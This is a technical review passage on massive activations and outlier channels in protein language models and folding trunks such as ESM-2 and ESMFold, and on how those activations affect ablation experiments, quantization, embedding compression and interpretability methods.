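*ProtFlow* (2025), which designs proteins in a compressed version of ESM-2's embedding space, gives more direct evidence. It links massive activations to outliers with "excessively small variances", as expected of nearly constant channels. But this evidence comes from ESM-2's own output, before ESMFold mixes the channels.

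However, at least one large channel in a protein model seems to carry biological information. In a doctoral thesis on protein language models, Villegas reports that one outlier dimension correlates strongly with intrinsic disorder, the tendency of some stretches of protein not to settle into a fixed shape. Losing information about disorder probably wouldn't explain the whole collapse in ESMFold, because CATH domains are mostly well folded.

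A channel can look nearly constant and still carry a lot of information. For example, a channel that averages 30 and varies by 2 varies twice as much as an ordinary channel that averages 0 and varies by 1. Testing whether the trunk uses that variation requires an intervention.

### The missing controls

Lu, Yan and colleagues do not report mean replacement or the removal of three ordinary channels. In LLaMA2, mean replacement showed that the model needed only a constant. The table shows how this control and three others would help to interpret the ESMFold result.

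| Control | If TM-score stays near 0.97 | If TM-score falls to about 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the three channels with their averages | The trunk needs only their constant values | The trunk needs their variation between residues |
| Zero three ordinary channels | The large channels matter more than ordinary ones | The trunk can't tolerate the loss of almost any three channels |
| Make an equally large change in a random direction | The damage is specific to the three channels | Any change of that size would ruin the prediction |
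| Zero one large channel at a time | That channel isn't essential on its own | Losing that channel alone is enough |

Mean replacement is the most important of these. It could also give an intermediate score, such as 0.6, which would suggest that the constant accounts for much of the damage but that the variation matters too.

Removing three ordinary channels would not be a very informative comparison, because it could do less damage simply by changing each residue's row less. If the large channels have values of at least 20, zeroing all three moves the row by at least $20\sqrt{3}$, or about 35. Zeroing three channels with values of 1 moves it by only about 1.7.

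Comparing against a random change of equal size avoids this problem. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues used this control when they copied pair states from one protein's run into another's to see whether the second protein would form the same long-range contacts. It did in 46% to 73% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for random changes of equal size, so the content of the copied states mattered. The channel-removal experiment has no such control.

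Replacing the three channels with their means would take little extra work. To compress the embedding, Lu, Yan and colleagues rescale each channel to between −1 and 1, using its minimum and maximum over a sample of 5,000 proteins. Their code page, *CHEAP (Compressed Hourglass Embedding Adaptation of Proteins)*, provides these statistics. Setting the three channels to zero after rescaling, and then undoing the rescaling, would replace each one with the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. For a nearly constant channel, this midpoint is close to the mean.

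### Do these channels help to predict contacts?

Lu, Yan and colleagues suggest that massive activations may play an interpretable role in how structural information emerges. They reason that massive activations dominate attention patterns in other models, and that attention in protein language models learns which residues touch. They leave the idea for future work.

The channel-removal experiment can't test this idea as it applies to ESM-2, because the three channels are removed after ESM-2 has finished running. The removal therefore doesn't change ESM-2's attention patterns or any contacts they encode. The trunk doesn't receive those attention patterns, so it has to compute contacts from the residues' rows.

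ESMFold's trunk computes much of the information about which residues are in contact. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect contacts from ESM-2's final layer, then added features from the trunk. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trunk features raised the score by 0.318, while shuffled features changed it by at most about 0.010.

If the three channels have the same values for every pair of residues, they can't indicate which residues touch. They could still be necessary for computing contacts, as the constant $a$ is for the products above. Any intervention that ruins the structure will also ruin its contacts, so the drop in TM-score doesn't show a special connection between the channels and contacts.

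Knowing when the damage occurs would be more informative. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues found that information flow from residue rows into the pair table peaks at blocks 1 and 2. When they transferred a structural motif by copying residue rows at the start of the trunk, disabling this flow in the early blocks almost completely prevented the transfer. Disabling it only after block 12 had no such effect. Researchers could zero the three channels at the start and restore their values after block 12. If the structure still collapsed, the trunk probably needs the channels while it fills the pair table, but if the structure recovered, their main role would be later.

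### Do large values explain why ESMFold mixes layers?

Lu, Yan and colleagues point out that the original ESMFold paper gave no explicit reason for averaging all of ESM-2's layers, and suggest that the large values in later layers may partly explain it. The final layer's weight of 0.90 counts against this. In Meta's code, all 37 weights start equal, at about 0.027 each, so training moved almost all the weight to the final layer, which should cause the most trouble if the suggestion is right.

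A layer with a small weight can still have a lot of influence if its values are very large. Parsan and colleagues tested the influence directly by removing every layer except the last. The average RMSD was 2.9 Å, compared with 3.1 Å for the full model, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between proteins. They had excluded proteins that ESMFold predicted badly, so intermediate layers might still help with harder cases.

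Averaging across layers would also be a poor way to avoid large values, because it includes spikes from intermediate layers that using only the final layer would exclude.

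## Do very large activations also appear inside the folding trunk?

Like ESM-2, the trunk could hold massive activations because its blocks normalize only the copies they work on and add their results to running totals. Its sequence representation starts with three channels that average more than 20 in magnitude. The best evidence for the pair representation comes from *LightNobel* (Han, Choi and Kim, 2025), which found large values throughout ESMFold's pair table, but its statistics can't show whether any of those values is massive.

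### A token for every pair of residues

In the pair representation, a token is the vector of 128 numbers for one pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 tokens, because $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ are separate pairs and each residue is also paired with itself. The usual definition of a massive activation still applies, with the median taken over all $300 \times 300 \times 128$ magnitudes.

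Each trunk block updates the token for residues $i$ and $j$ using tokens that link them to a third residue $k$. The motive is geometric, since the distance from $i$ to $j$ can't exceed the distance from $i$ to $k$ plus the distance from $k$ to $j$. Triangular multiplication computes two vectors, $a$ and $b$, from each normalized token and combines them:

$$\Delta z_{ij} = g_{ij} \odot W\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\sum_k a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}\right)$$

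Here $g_{ij}$ is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The sum has one term for every residue, so it could become very large in a long protein, but the normalization rescales it before $W$ is applied. A second version of the step uses the pairs in the opposite direction.

Triangular attention works on one row of the pair table at a time. Ran, Lowman and colleagues (2026), in *TurboPairFormer*, describe it for OpenFold3, an open version of AlphaFold3. For a fixed residue $o$, the pair $(o,q)$ attends to every pair $(o,k)$ with the score

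$$S_{qk} = \frac{Q_q \cdot K_k}{\sqrt{D}} + \mathrm{bias}_{qk}$$

where $Q_q$ and $K_k$ are the query and key, $D$ is their length, and the bias comes from the token for $q$ and $k$. The score therefore draws on all three sides of the triangle. Because each residue has its own row, doubling the length of a protein makes this step eight times as expensive.

Softmax makes the attention weights in each row sum to one, so a pair token could become an attention sink, as a text token can. The pair $(o,o)$ would suit this role because the distance from a residue to itself is always zero, which leaves little information for its token to carry. No study seems to have tested this. Sinks may be less likely here because triangular attention multiplies each head's output by a token-dependent gate, and gates of that kind removed most sinks and shrank the largest activations in a 7-billion-parameter text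 model.

### What LightNobel measured

Han and colleagues were designing a chip to run ESMFold on long proteins. The main obstacle is the pair table, because it grows with the square of the protein's length. At 2,034 residues, the activations peak at 144 GB, about 24 times as much memory as the model's weights. To decide how to compress them, the team examined pair tokens from four standard protein test sets, CAMEO and CASP14 to CASP16, and grouped the activations by where they occur in a block.

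| Location | Average magnitude | Outliers per token |
|---|---|---|
| On the residual path, before normalization | 82.14 | 2.31 |
| After normalization, before a linear layer | 4.05 | 1.69 |
| Elsewhere in the block | 3.85 | 0.64 |

An outlier in this table is a value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a token's 128 values followed a normal distribution, an average of about 0.35 would be outliers. Tokens on the residual path have nearly seven times as many.

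The large values are also arranged differently from those in text models. In LLaMA2, massive activations occur in two fixed channels, while the other channels of the same token have ordinary values. In ESMFold's pair table, Han and colleagues found that all channels of a given token cover a similar range, but values vary a lot between tokens, with outliers clustered at certain positions. They attribute this to the pattern of distances between the protein's residues.

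If that explanation is right, the large values depend on the protein's shape, whereas LLaMA2's massive activations are nearly the same for every input. But the positions of the large values might instead reflect separation along the chain. The trunk's initial pair table encodes that separation, and residues that are close along the chain are also close in space, so the two patterns partly overlap. Comparing pairs with the same separation along the chain but different distances in space would distinguish the two explanations.

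The average of 82.14 is close to the minimum magnitude of 100 for a massive activation, but it says little about the ratio to the median. Here are two invented tokens that would both fit the first row of the table:

| | 126 ordinary values | 2 large values | Average magnitude | Large value ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token with two spikes | ±0.5 | 5,225 | 82 | 10,450 |
| Token with a large overall scale | ±77 | 400 | 82 | 5.2 |

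Both tokens have exactly two outliers. The finding that all channels cover a similar range favors the second kind. In that case a massive activation would have to reach about 80,000, more than float16 can represent. However, the published plot shows only three randomly chosen channels, which would miss a spike confined to two of the 128 channels about 95% of the time.

The averages after normalization also don't show whether very large activations appear inside the trunk. Without the learned gains and offsets, the average magnitude after normalization could not exceed 1, so the measured 4.05 depends heavily on those learned values, which Han and colleagues don't report.

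### Why three standard deviations is not enough

Han and colleagues define an outlier relative to the group of values that share a scaling factor, which in their scheme is one token. This puts a ceiling on how extreme any value can look. Suppose one of $n$ numbers lies a distance $d$ from their mean. The deviations of all $n$ numbers sum to zero, so the other $n-1$ must together balance $d$, and their squares add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$. The variance is then

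$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{1}{n}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{n-1}$$

With 128 numbers, the limit is $\sqrt{127}$, or about 11.3. The next table shows what happens when one value grows and the other 127 stay at 1 or −1.

| Largest value ÷ median | Standard deviations from the mean | Outliers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
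| 20 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 11.3 | 1 |

The rule gives the same count for a value 4 times the median and one 20,000 times the median. Even the exact number of standard deviations would barely differ between the last two rows. A very large value can also make the rule miss a smaller one by inflating the standard deviation.

Layer normalization puts each token's values on the same scale, so counting those beyond three standard deviations describes the next step's input before the learned gains are applied. This count is suitable for a compression scheme, but massive activations are defined in the hidden state before normalization.

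### How LightNobel compresses the pair table

Quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to a small set of levels. For a token whose largest magnitude is $M$, a scheme with $m$ bits uses steps of size

$$\text{step} = \frac{M}{2^{m-1}-1}$$

With 8 bits and $M = 400$, the step is about 3.1, so a value of 1 rounds to zero. If the scheme stores the 400 separately and the next largest value is 40, the step falls to about 0.3 and a value of 1 no longer rounds to zero.

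LightNobel gives each token its own quantization step and varies the number of bits by location. On the residual path, it stores the four largest values in 16 bits and the other 124 in 8 bits. After normalization, it again stores four values in 16 bits, but the rest in 4 bits. Elsewhere it uses 4 bits for all values. The chip selects the largest values again for every token, which is practical because a token has only 128 numbers.

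The TM-score changed by less than 0.001 from that of unmodified ESMFold on CAMEO, CASP14 and CASP15. Several 8-bit schemes, including PTQ4Protein, an earlier method for protein models, lost less than 0.002 but needed more memory. Separate storage matters on the residual path. With the ordinary values stored in 8 bits, accuracy fell when the scheme protected fewer than four values per token, and with 4 bits it had to protect 32 per token.

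These tests show that the large values make rounding less accurate, but not what the trunk uses them for. Rounding a large value poorly also makes its neighbors less precise, so either error could lower the TM-score. Setting the large values to zero and, separately, replacing them with their averages would be more informative. If they follow the protein's distance pattern, replacing them with averages over many proteins should damage the prediction, whereas the same change was harmless in LLaMA2.

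### What the trunk's two tables carry at each depth

Whether large pair values could encode distance depends partly on when distance information appears. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this in ESMFold, OpenFold (an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2) and Boltz-1 (an open model similar to AlphaFold3). In all three, the sequence representation passes chemical information to the pair table early, and the pair table builds up distances later.

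Simple classifiers predicting a residue's electric charge from ESMFold's pair tokens performed near chance at block 0, improved until about block 15, and became somewhat worse after block 35. To test whether the trunk uses this information, the researchers changed the sequence representation so that two neighboring helices appeared to carry opposite charges. This turned the region into a hairpin, two strands lying side by side, in up to 20% of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8% in Boltz-1. Random changes of the same size almost never produced a hairpin.

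Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between ESMFold's pair table and its sequence representation. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break each vector into a few recurring features, and had a language model label the features. Among the features it could classify as describing either sequence or geometry, 91% in the pair table described geometry, compared with 57% in the sequence representation.

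The geometry improves unevenly across layers. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, trained linear read-outs on OpenFold's pair table after each of its 48 layers to predict distances in OpenFold's own final structure, using 552 proteins that the model predicts well. Accuracy ($R^2$) rose from 0.50 to 0.83 by layer 18, barely changed until layer 33, and then climbed to 0.93. The predicted distances violated the triangle inequality most around layers 6–10 and 30–34, with a low point at layers 20–22.

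Khire and colleagues propose that the trunk alternates between gathering evolutionary information and making distances consistent. They caution that the rise and fall of violations may not reflect refinement by the trunk, because shuffling the read-out's errors produced a similar trend.

These results suggest testing the LightNobel explanation by comparing the outlier pattern across blocks. If the outliers follow distances, the pattern should be weak in the first blocks and match the final structure more closely in later ones. It should already be clear in the first blocks if the outliers instead follow separation along the chain. Han and colleagues report averages over the whole trunk, so their figures can't distinguish the two cases.

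The size of a pair token also matters less than its direction. In one comparison, scaling the whole pair table, which makes the predicted protein expand or contract, changed the average distance between residues by 6.89 Å, while random noise of the same magnitude changed it by only 0.05 Å. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues also shifted selected pair tokens along the direction that encodes distance. The targeted residues moved about 10.9 Å farther apart, and the result was almost identical with the table's overall length held fixed. The size of a value therefore doesn't show how much it influences the fold.

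### Which trunks have a published profile?

No profile comparing the largest activations with the median appears to exist for the trunk of any folding model, including ESMFold, AlphaFold2, OpenFold and Boltz-1. The published profile for ESM-2 stops before the trunk, and the plot of ESMFold's three large channels shows only the trunk's input.

Studies of these trunks either report the size of activations in forms that would hide a spike or don't report it at all.

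| Study | Trunk | What it reports about size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | ESMFold | Average magnitude and number of outliers | Largest value, median and depth |
| Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues | ESMFold, OpenFold, Boltz-1 | Length of the updates between the two tables, rescaled within each pathway | Absolute size and single values |
| Liu and colleagues | ESMFold | Magnitude as a weak predictor of accuracy | The magnitudes themselves |
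| Khire and colleagues | OpenFold | Nothing; the linear read-outs standardize every channel | All magnitudes |

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the size of a representation is informative. The magnitude of a residue's representation at block 24 predicted its true accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.08, compared with 0.56 for the sparse autoencoder's features. This result is consistent either with a massive activation that barely changes between residues or with no massive activations at all.

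A profile should be easy to produce for OpenFold, because Khire and colleagues have already saved its pair table after every layer for their 552 proteins. They would only need to compute the largest magnitudes and the median. The positions matter as much as the sizes, because a spike at pairs of a residue with itself would suggest a constant, while a spike at pairs of distant residues would suggest geometric information. For ESMFold, a separate profile of the sequence representation could show whether channels 37, 274 and 641 stay large through all 48 blocks or an early block cancels them.

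## How do large activations affect compression, low-precision computing and interpretation?

Large activations make it harder to store a protein model's internal values in fewer bits, compress them into a smaller table or measure how similar they are. In ESMFold, a standard 8-bit scheme noticeably lowers accuracy, mostly because it rounds the hidden states of ESM-2's late layers too coarsely. Good remedies exist, but several remove the large values before anyone has described them.

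### How one value uses up an 8-bit scale

Simple 8-bit quantization has up to 256 evenly spaced levels, which are $M/127$ apart when $M$ is the largest magnitude. The table shows four ordinary values quantized on their own scale and on a scale shared with an activation of 1,000.

| Original value | After rounding, $M = 2$ | After rounding, $M = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| −0.74 | −0.74 | 0 |
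| 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1.90 | 1.91 | 0 |

With the large activation present, the quantization levels are about 7.9 apart, and every value below 3.9 in magnitude rounds to zero. If all the other values in a row are that small, the next block receives only the large entry, which isn't enough to distinguish one residue from another.

Capping the large value doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a row of 2,560 channels has one entry at 1,000 and the rest have a typical size of 1. A cap of 100 puts the quantization levels within 0.8 of each other, but it also lowers the row's root mean square from 19.8 to 2.2, so the ordinary entries are nine times too large after normalization. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025), an overview of quantization, notes that clipping or zeroing outliers makes transformers perform worse.

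Floating-point formats avoid the problem because each number has its own scale. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so adding 1 to an activation of 1,000 leaves it unchanged. But a value of 0.31 in the next channel keeps its precision.

### Rounding ESMFold to 8 bits

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of these effects in a protein model in *Exploring Post-Training Quantization of Protein Language Models*. They rounded values in different parts of ESMFold to evenly spaced 8-bit levels, setting the ranges in advance with 100 proteins outside the test sets. The table gives average TM-scores, multiplied by 100, for 143 proteins from CAMEO and 34 difficult domains from CASP14.

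| Numbers rounded to 8 bits | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.09 | 52.52 |
| All weights | 80.03 | 52.35 |
| All activations | 74.17 | 50.06 |
| All weights and activations | 73.43 | 49.87 |
| Only inputs to layer normalization | 75.57 | 50.34 |
| Only those inputs in layers 26 to 35 | 76.24 | 50.89 |
| Only outputs of layer normalization | 79.48 | 51.20 |
| Only attention weights | 78.09 | 52.46 |

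Rounding the weights causes almost no loss. Among the activations, rounding the inputs to layer normalization causes the largest loss, 4.52 points on CAMEO. In a pre-norm model such as ESM-2, these inputs are the hidden state itself, where large values can accumulate. Peng and colleagues found that these inputs have wide, lopsided ranges, which suggests that the most extreme values mostly have the same sign.

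They also found that the rounding error grows after normalization, especially in layers 34 and 35. This may be because ESM-2 has learned large gains for its ordinary channels to make up for how much the large values shrink them. Those gains would also enlarge the rounding errors.

The loss from attention weights probably has a different cause. If their scale runs from 0 to 1, any weight below about 0.002 rounds to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over more than about 510 residues would then have all its weights rounded to zero. The CAMEO proteins have up to 700 residues and the CASP14 domains at most 405, which would explain why only the CAMEO score fell much.

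### What the result implies about depth

Layers 26 to 35 are almost certainly the last ten layers of ESM-2. Peng and colleagues call layers 34 and 35 the "final layers", which fits ESM-2 3B's 36 layers, numbered from 0, but not the folding trunk's 48 blocks. Uniform rounding also damages ESM-2 without the trunk. The accuracy of contacts predicted from ESM-2's attention fell from 50.15% to 46.27%.

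Rounding the normalization inputs in those ten layers alone lowers the CAMEO score by 3.85 points, which is 85% of the loss from rounding them in every layer. On CASP14 the share is 75%. This is consistent with Lu, Yan and colleagues' published profile of ESM-2 3B, in which the largest values grow with depth.

The shares don't show exactly how much of the damage comes from each layer, because the losses aren't additive. On CAMEO, rounding each of five kinds of activation separately loses a total of 7.50 points, more than the 5.92 points lost by rounding all activations together. Another reason late layers could matter more is that ESMFold gives ESM-2's final layer 0.90 of the weight, so an error there goes almost directly to the trunk, whereas later layers may partly correct an early error. Rounding only layers 0 to 9, and then only layers 10 to 19, would give a fairer comparison, especially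 if reported with the range of values in each layer.

### Giving ordinary values their own levels

Peng and colleagues' remedy, PTQ4Protein, divides the range into a narrow central region and two long tails, and gives each its own evenly spaced levels. For a range of −1,000 to 1,000, their formula puts the boundaries near −6.8 and 6.8. The levels in the center are then about 0.11 apart instead of 7.9, so 0.31 is rounded to 0.27 and 1.90 to 1.86.

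| Scheme for weights and activations | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 80.09 | 52.52 |
| Uniform, 8 bits | 73.43 | 49.87 |
| Piecewise, 8 bits | 80.01 | 52.16 |
| Uniform, 6 bits | 71.50 | 47.24 |
| Piecewise, 6 bits | 79.97 | 52.03 |

The 8-bit comparison gives the piecewise scheme a slight advantage because its three pieces have 128 levels each, or 384 in total, and 8 bits can represent only 256. But the 6-bit piecewise version still does far better with 96 levels than the uniform scheme does with 256, so the placement of the levels matters much more than their number.

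Piecewise levels make ESM-2 the easier part of ESMFold to compress. Rounding it to 8 bits lowers the CAMEO score by 0.03 points, compared with 0.07 for the trunk and structure module. Rounding the whole model reduces its memory use from 13.8 GB to 3.5 GB.

In OmegaFold, another folding model built on a protein language model, uniform 8-bit rounding similarly lowered the CAMEO score from 76.11 to 70.23. The piecewise scheme restored it to 75.95.

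The lengths of the calibration proteins also affected the result. The piecewise model's CAMEO score was 80.01 with an even spread of lengths, 79.32 with mostly long proteins and 78.86 with mostly short ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that short proteins don't produce the full range of activations. If so, the extreme values in ESMFold depend at least somewhat on the input, unlike those in LLaMA2. But missing the largest values can't be the only problem, because mostly long proteins also gave a lower score than the even spread.

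### Remedies for massive activations and outlier channels

The best way to preserve the precision of ordinary values depends on where the large ones are. If one residue has an activation of 1,000, scaling each residue separately limits the loss of precision to that residue's row. If a channel is near 1,000 at every residue, scaling each residue separately doesn't help, but scaling each channel separately does.

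Researchers could test where the harmful values in ESM-2 are by rounding the hidden states of layers 26 to 35 with one scale per residue, and then again with one scale per channel. If per-residue scales restored the TM-score, the harmful values would be at a few residues, as massive activations are. If only per-channel scales restored it, the values would belong to outlier channels. PTQ4Protein's results can't show which pattern is present because its central region protects ordinary values in both cases.

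Work on text models offers three main remedies, according to *CodeQuant2* (2026):

- **Higher precision.** The model stores the outliers separately in more bits, as LightNobel does in ESMFold's pair table.
- **Channel scaling.** Dividing a channel by 10 and multiplying the matching weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. It makes the activations easier to round but the weights harder.
- **Rotation.** Multiplying each row by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, and the weights by its transpose, also leaves the output unchanged:

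$$(xQ)(Q^\top W) = xW$$

A suitable rotation of 2,560 channels turns a single entry with value 1,000 into 2,560 entries of about 20 in magnitude. The largest value is then about 20 times the size of an ordinary one instead of 1,000 times, so the quantization levels can be much closer together.

*SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) combined scaling with rotation to handle massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At 4 bits, this closed about 10% to 30% of the remaining gap to the 16-bit models. In newer work on proteins, Hu and colleagues use rotation to store ESM-2's keys and values in 3 bits.

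Another approach is to train a model that has fewer outliers. *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal* (2025) tests this in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. It replaces softmax with a version that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one, which is similar to the explicit attention biases tested in GPT-2 but simpler. With 4-bit weights and activations, average performance fell by 17% in the modified model and by 95% in the original. A second variant with larger outliers also lost a lot of accuracy at 4 bits. The result makes the same change worth trying in ESM-2, although ESM-2 models proteins rather than DNA.

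### Rescaling each channel before compression

Lu, Yan and colleagues wanted a smaller version of ESMFold's embedding, partly so that other models could learn to generate proteins from it. Before compressing the embedding, they rescale each of its 1,024 channels separately:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}\,(c_{\max} - c_{\min}) + c_{\min}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the channel's smallest and largest values in the paper's sample of proteins, and the new range runs from $c_{\min} = -1$ to $c_{\max} = 1$. The paper's formula has the final $c_{\min}$ inside the bracket, which would produce a range of 0 to 1. This looks like a misprint, since the paper gives the intended limits as −1 and 1.

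The table applies the corrected formula to three invented channels.

| Channel | Minimum | Maximum | Two residues before | Two residues after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier channel | 25 | 35 | 28 and 32 | −0.4 and 0.4 |
| Ordinary channel | −2 | 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Ordinary channel with one spike | −2 | 1,000 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.997 and −0.995 |

Rescaling by minimum and maximum puts the outlier channel on the same scale as the ordinary one and keeps its variation between residues visible. In the third channel, the spike takes up almost the whole range, so the other residues' values become nearly identical. This method therefore suits outlier channels but not massive activations. Lu, Yan and colleagues report that the rescaled values look closer to a bell curve, which is a further hint that channels 37, 274 and 641 are outlier channels.

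The method also depends on the most extreme value in the sample. A channel's maximum can vary across protein collections even when its average is stable, so a new protein could have values outside the range of −1 to 1.

*ProtFlow* handles spikes more directly. It standardizes the ESM-2 embeddings (subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation), limits extreme values with a saturation function, and then rescales the result using the minimum and maximum. The saturation function also matters for nearly constant channels, because standardizing magnifies their small deviations. If a channel stays near 30 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 becomes 10.

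### How far the embedding can shrink

After rescaling, Lu, Yan and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the embedding through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. They report that it can reduce the number of channels from 1,024 to 8, and the length eightfold, while keeping the predicted structure accurate to within 2 Å. If both reductions apply together, a protein of 300 residues would need about 300 numbers instead of 307,000.

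The detailed results suggest a trade-off between reducing length and reducing channels. At full length, 32 channels kept the structure within 1.34 Å of ESMFold's original prediction, but at half length it took 64. The amino acid sequence could be recovered with as few as 8 channels. Compression harmed predictions of protein function more than it harmed structure or sequence.

This compression is consistent with the collapse the same group saw after setting the three largest channels to zero. The decoder uses each channel's stored minimum and maximum to reverse the rescaling, which restores the channel's constant part. The compressed numbers only have to describe how the channel varies between residues.

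### How much does rescaling help?

Lu, Yan and colleagues say that rescaling made simple diffusion experiments much more stable, but they give no figures. A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise step by step. Noise with a typical size of 1 would hide most ordinary channels but barely disturb a channel with values near 30, so it makes sense to put all channels on the same scale before adding noise.

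Later work doesn't isolate the benefit either. Lu, Yan and colleagues tried diffusion with and without the compressed embedding for PLAID, the protein generator described in *Generating All-Atom Protein Structure from Sequence-Only Training Data*. Without compression, the generated proteins were poor and often repetitive, even at a length of 128 residues. The team suspects the uncompressed embedding has too many dimensions. But compression also shortened the sequence and let them limit values to between −1 and 1 during generation, so several things changed at once.

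High dimension alone doesn't seem to rule out good results. Meshchaninov, Strashnov and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion on language model encodings for protein sequence generation*, standardized each channel of several protein embeddings and trained the same kind of diffusion model on all of them. Proteins generated from the uncompressed ESM-2 3B embedding had an average pLDDT of 83.4, compared with 81.9 for Lu, Yan and colleagues' compressed embedding at full length and 78.8 at half length. Standardizing may be why the uncompressed version worked, but the team did not report a run without it.

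*ProtFlow* compared different compression ratios using small ESM-2 models. Reducing the channels 16-fold brought the generated proteins closer to natural ones, cutting a measure of the difference from 2.09 to 1.13 for longer proteins. Because this experiment compares compression ratios, it doesn't show how much the saturation step contributed. Training the same diffusion model on uncompressed raw, rescaled and saturated embeddings would measure that contribution.

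### Similarity and length

Researchers often compare two residues by the cosine similarity of their rows, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Outlier channels make unrelated residues look alike. Suppose three of 1,024 channels are at 30 for every residue, and the others vary randomly around zero with a typical size of 1. The cosine similarity of two unrelated residues is then about

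$$\frac{3 \times 30^2}{3 \times 30^2 + 1{,}021} \approx 0.73$$

Without the three channels, the similarity between residues would be close to zero. A massive activation at a single residue instead makes that residue look unrelated to all the others, because its row points almost entirely along one channel.

The length of a row has the same weakness. In this example, three channels account for 73% of the squared length, so comparing lengths reveals little about the other 1,021. This can affect steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden state to change a property of its output. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, set the size of that vector relative to the average length of ESM-2's activations. If a raw hidden state had one entry of 1,000 and 2,559 ordinary entries of size 1, a steering vector a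 tenth as long as the whole state would be about twice the combined length of the ordinary entries. Hinjos and Urcelay standardize the activations for their model, which should reduce this risk.

Some methods aren't affected by a channel's overall size. Hinjos and Urcelay also tested how well single channels identify biological features, such as particular protein domains, and scored them by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the values. The best single channels of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 averaged 0.87 across 110 features. The same test on channels 37, 274 and 641 of ESMFold's embedding would show whether their small variations carry biological information.

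### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually learns its features by minimizing the squared difference between each row $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_c (x_c - \hat{x}_c)^2$$

Squared error gives large activations disproportionate influence. Suppose a model represents a 300-residue protein with 2,560 channels per residue, and every activation has a typical size of 1 except for one of 1,000. That one activation accounts for about 57% of the total squared magnitude. An autoencoder could cut its squared error by more than half by learning one feature for the spike and ignoring everything else. A high reconstruction score would then be weak evidence that the other features describe the protein well.

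A constant outlier channel is less harmful because most autoencoders have a learned offset that can absorb it. Liu and colleagues remove such constants in advance by subtracting the average row from the activations of ESMFold's trunk. Their autoencoders explain 86% to 90% of the variance in the sequence representation at the five blocks they studied. Subtracting the average keeps constant channels from inflating these figures, but channels that vary more still affect them more, and a channel with a standard deviation of 10 has as much influence as 100 channels with a standard deviation of 1.

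### Which steps remove the large values?

The effect of each preparation step depends on the kind of large value. In the table, the outlier channel has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. The massive activation is a value of 1,000 at one of 300 tokens, in a channel whose other values vary around zero with a typical size of 1.

| Step | Outlier channel | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the start and end tokens | Unchanged | Lost if it is on one of those tokens; otherwise unchanged |
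| Subtract the channel's average | Average falls from 30 to 0 | Falls from 1,000 to 997 |
| Standardize the channel | Average becomes 0 and standard deviation 1 | Becomes about 17; the channel's other values shrink to about 0.02 |
| Standardize, then cap values at 3 | Almost the same as standardizing | Becomes 3 |
| Divide each row by its length | Still dominates every row | Still dominates its row, but the row is no longer unusually long |

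Dropping the start and end tokens is the riskiest step for research on massive activations, because in text models these activations appear most often on the start token. The step is reasonable for other purposes. For example, Meshchaninov and colleagues exclude special tokens from training because the tokens' embeddings can contain irrelevant or harmful information. But a study that uses data without these tokens can't show whether ESM-2 has massive activations on them.

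Researchers can reverse both average subtraction and standardization if they keep the statistics, which are also useful for interpretation. For example, the average rows that Liu and colleagues subtract at five trunk blocks would already show what happens to ESMFold's three large channels inside the trunk.
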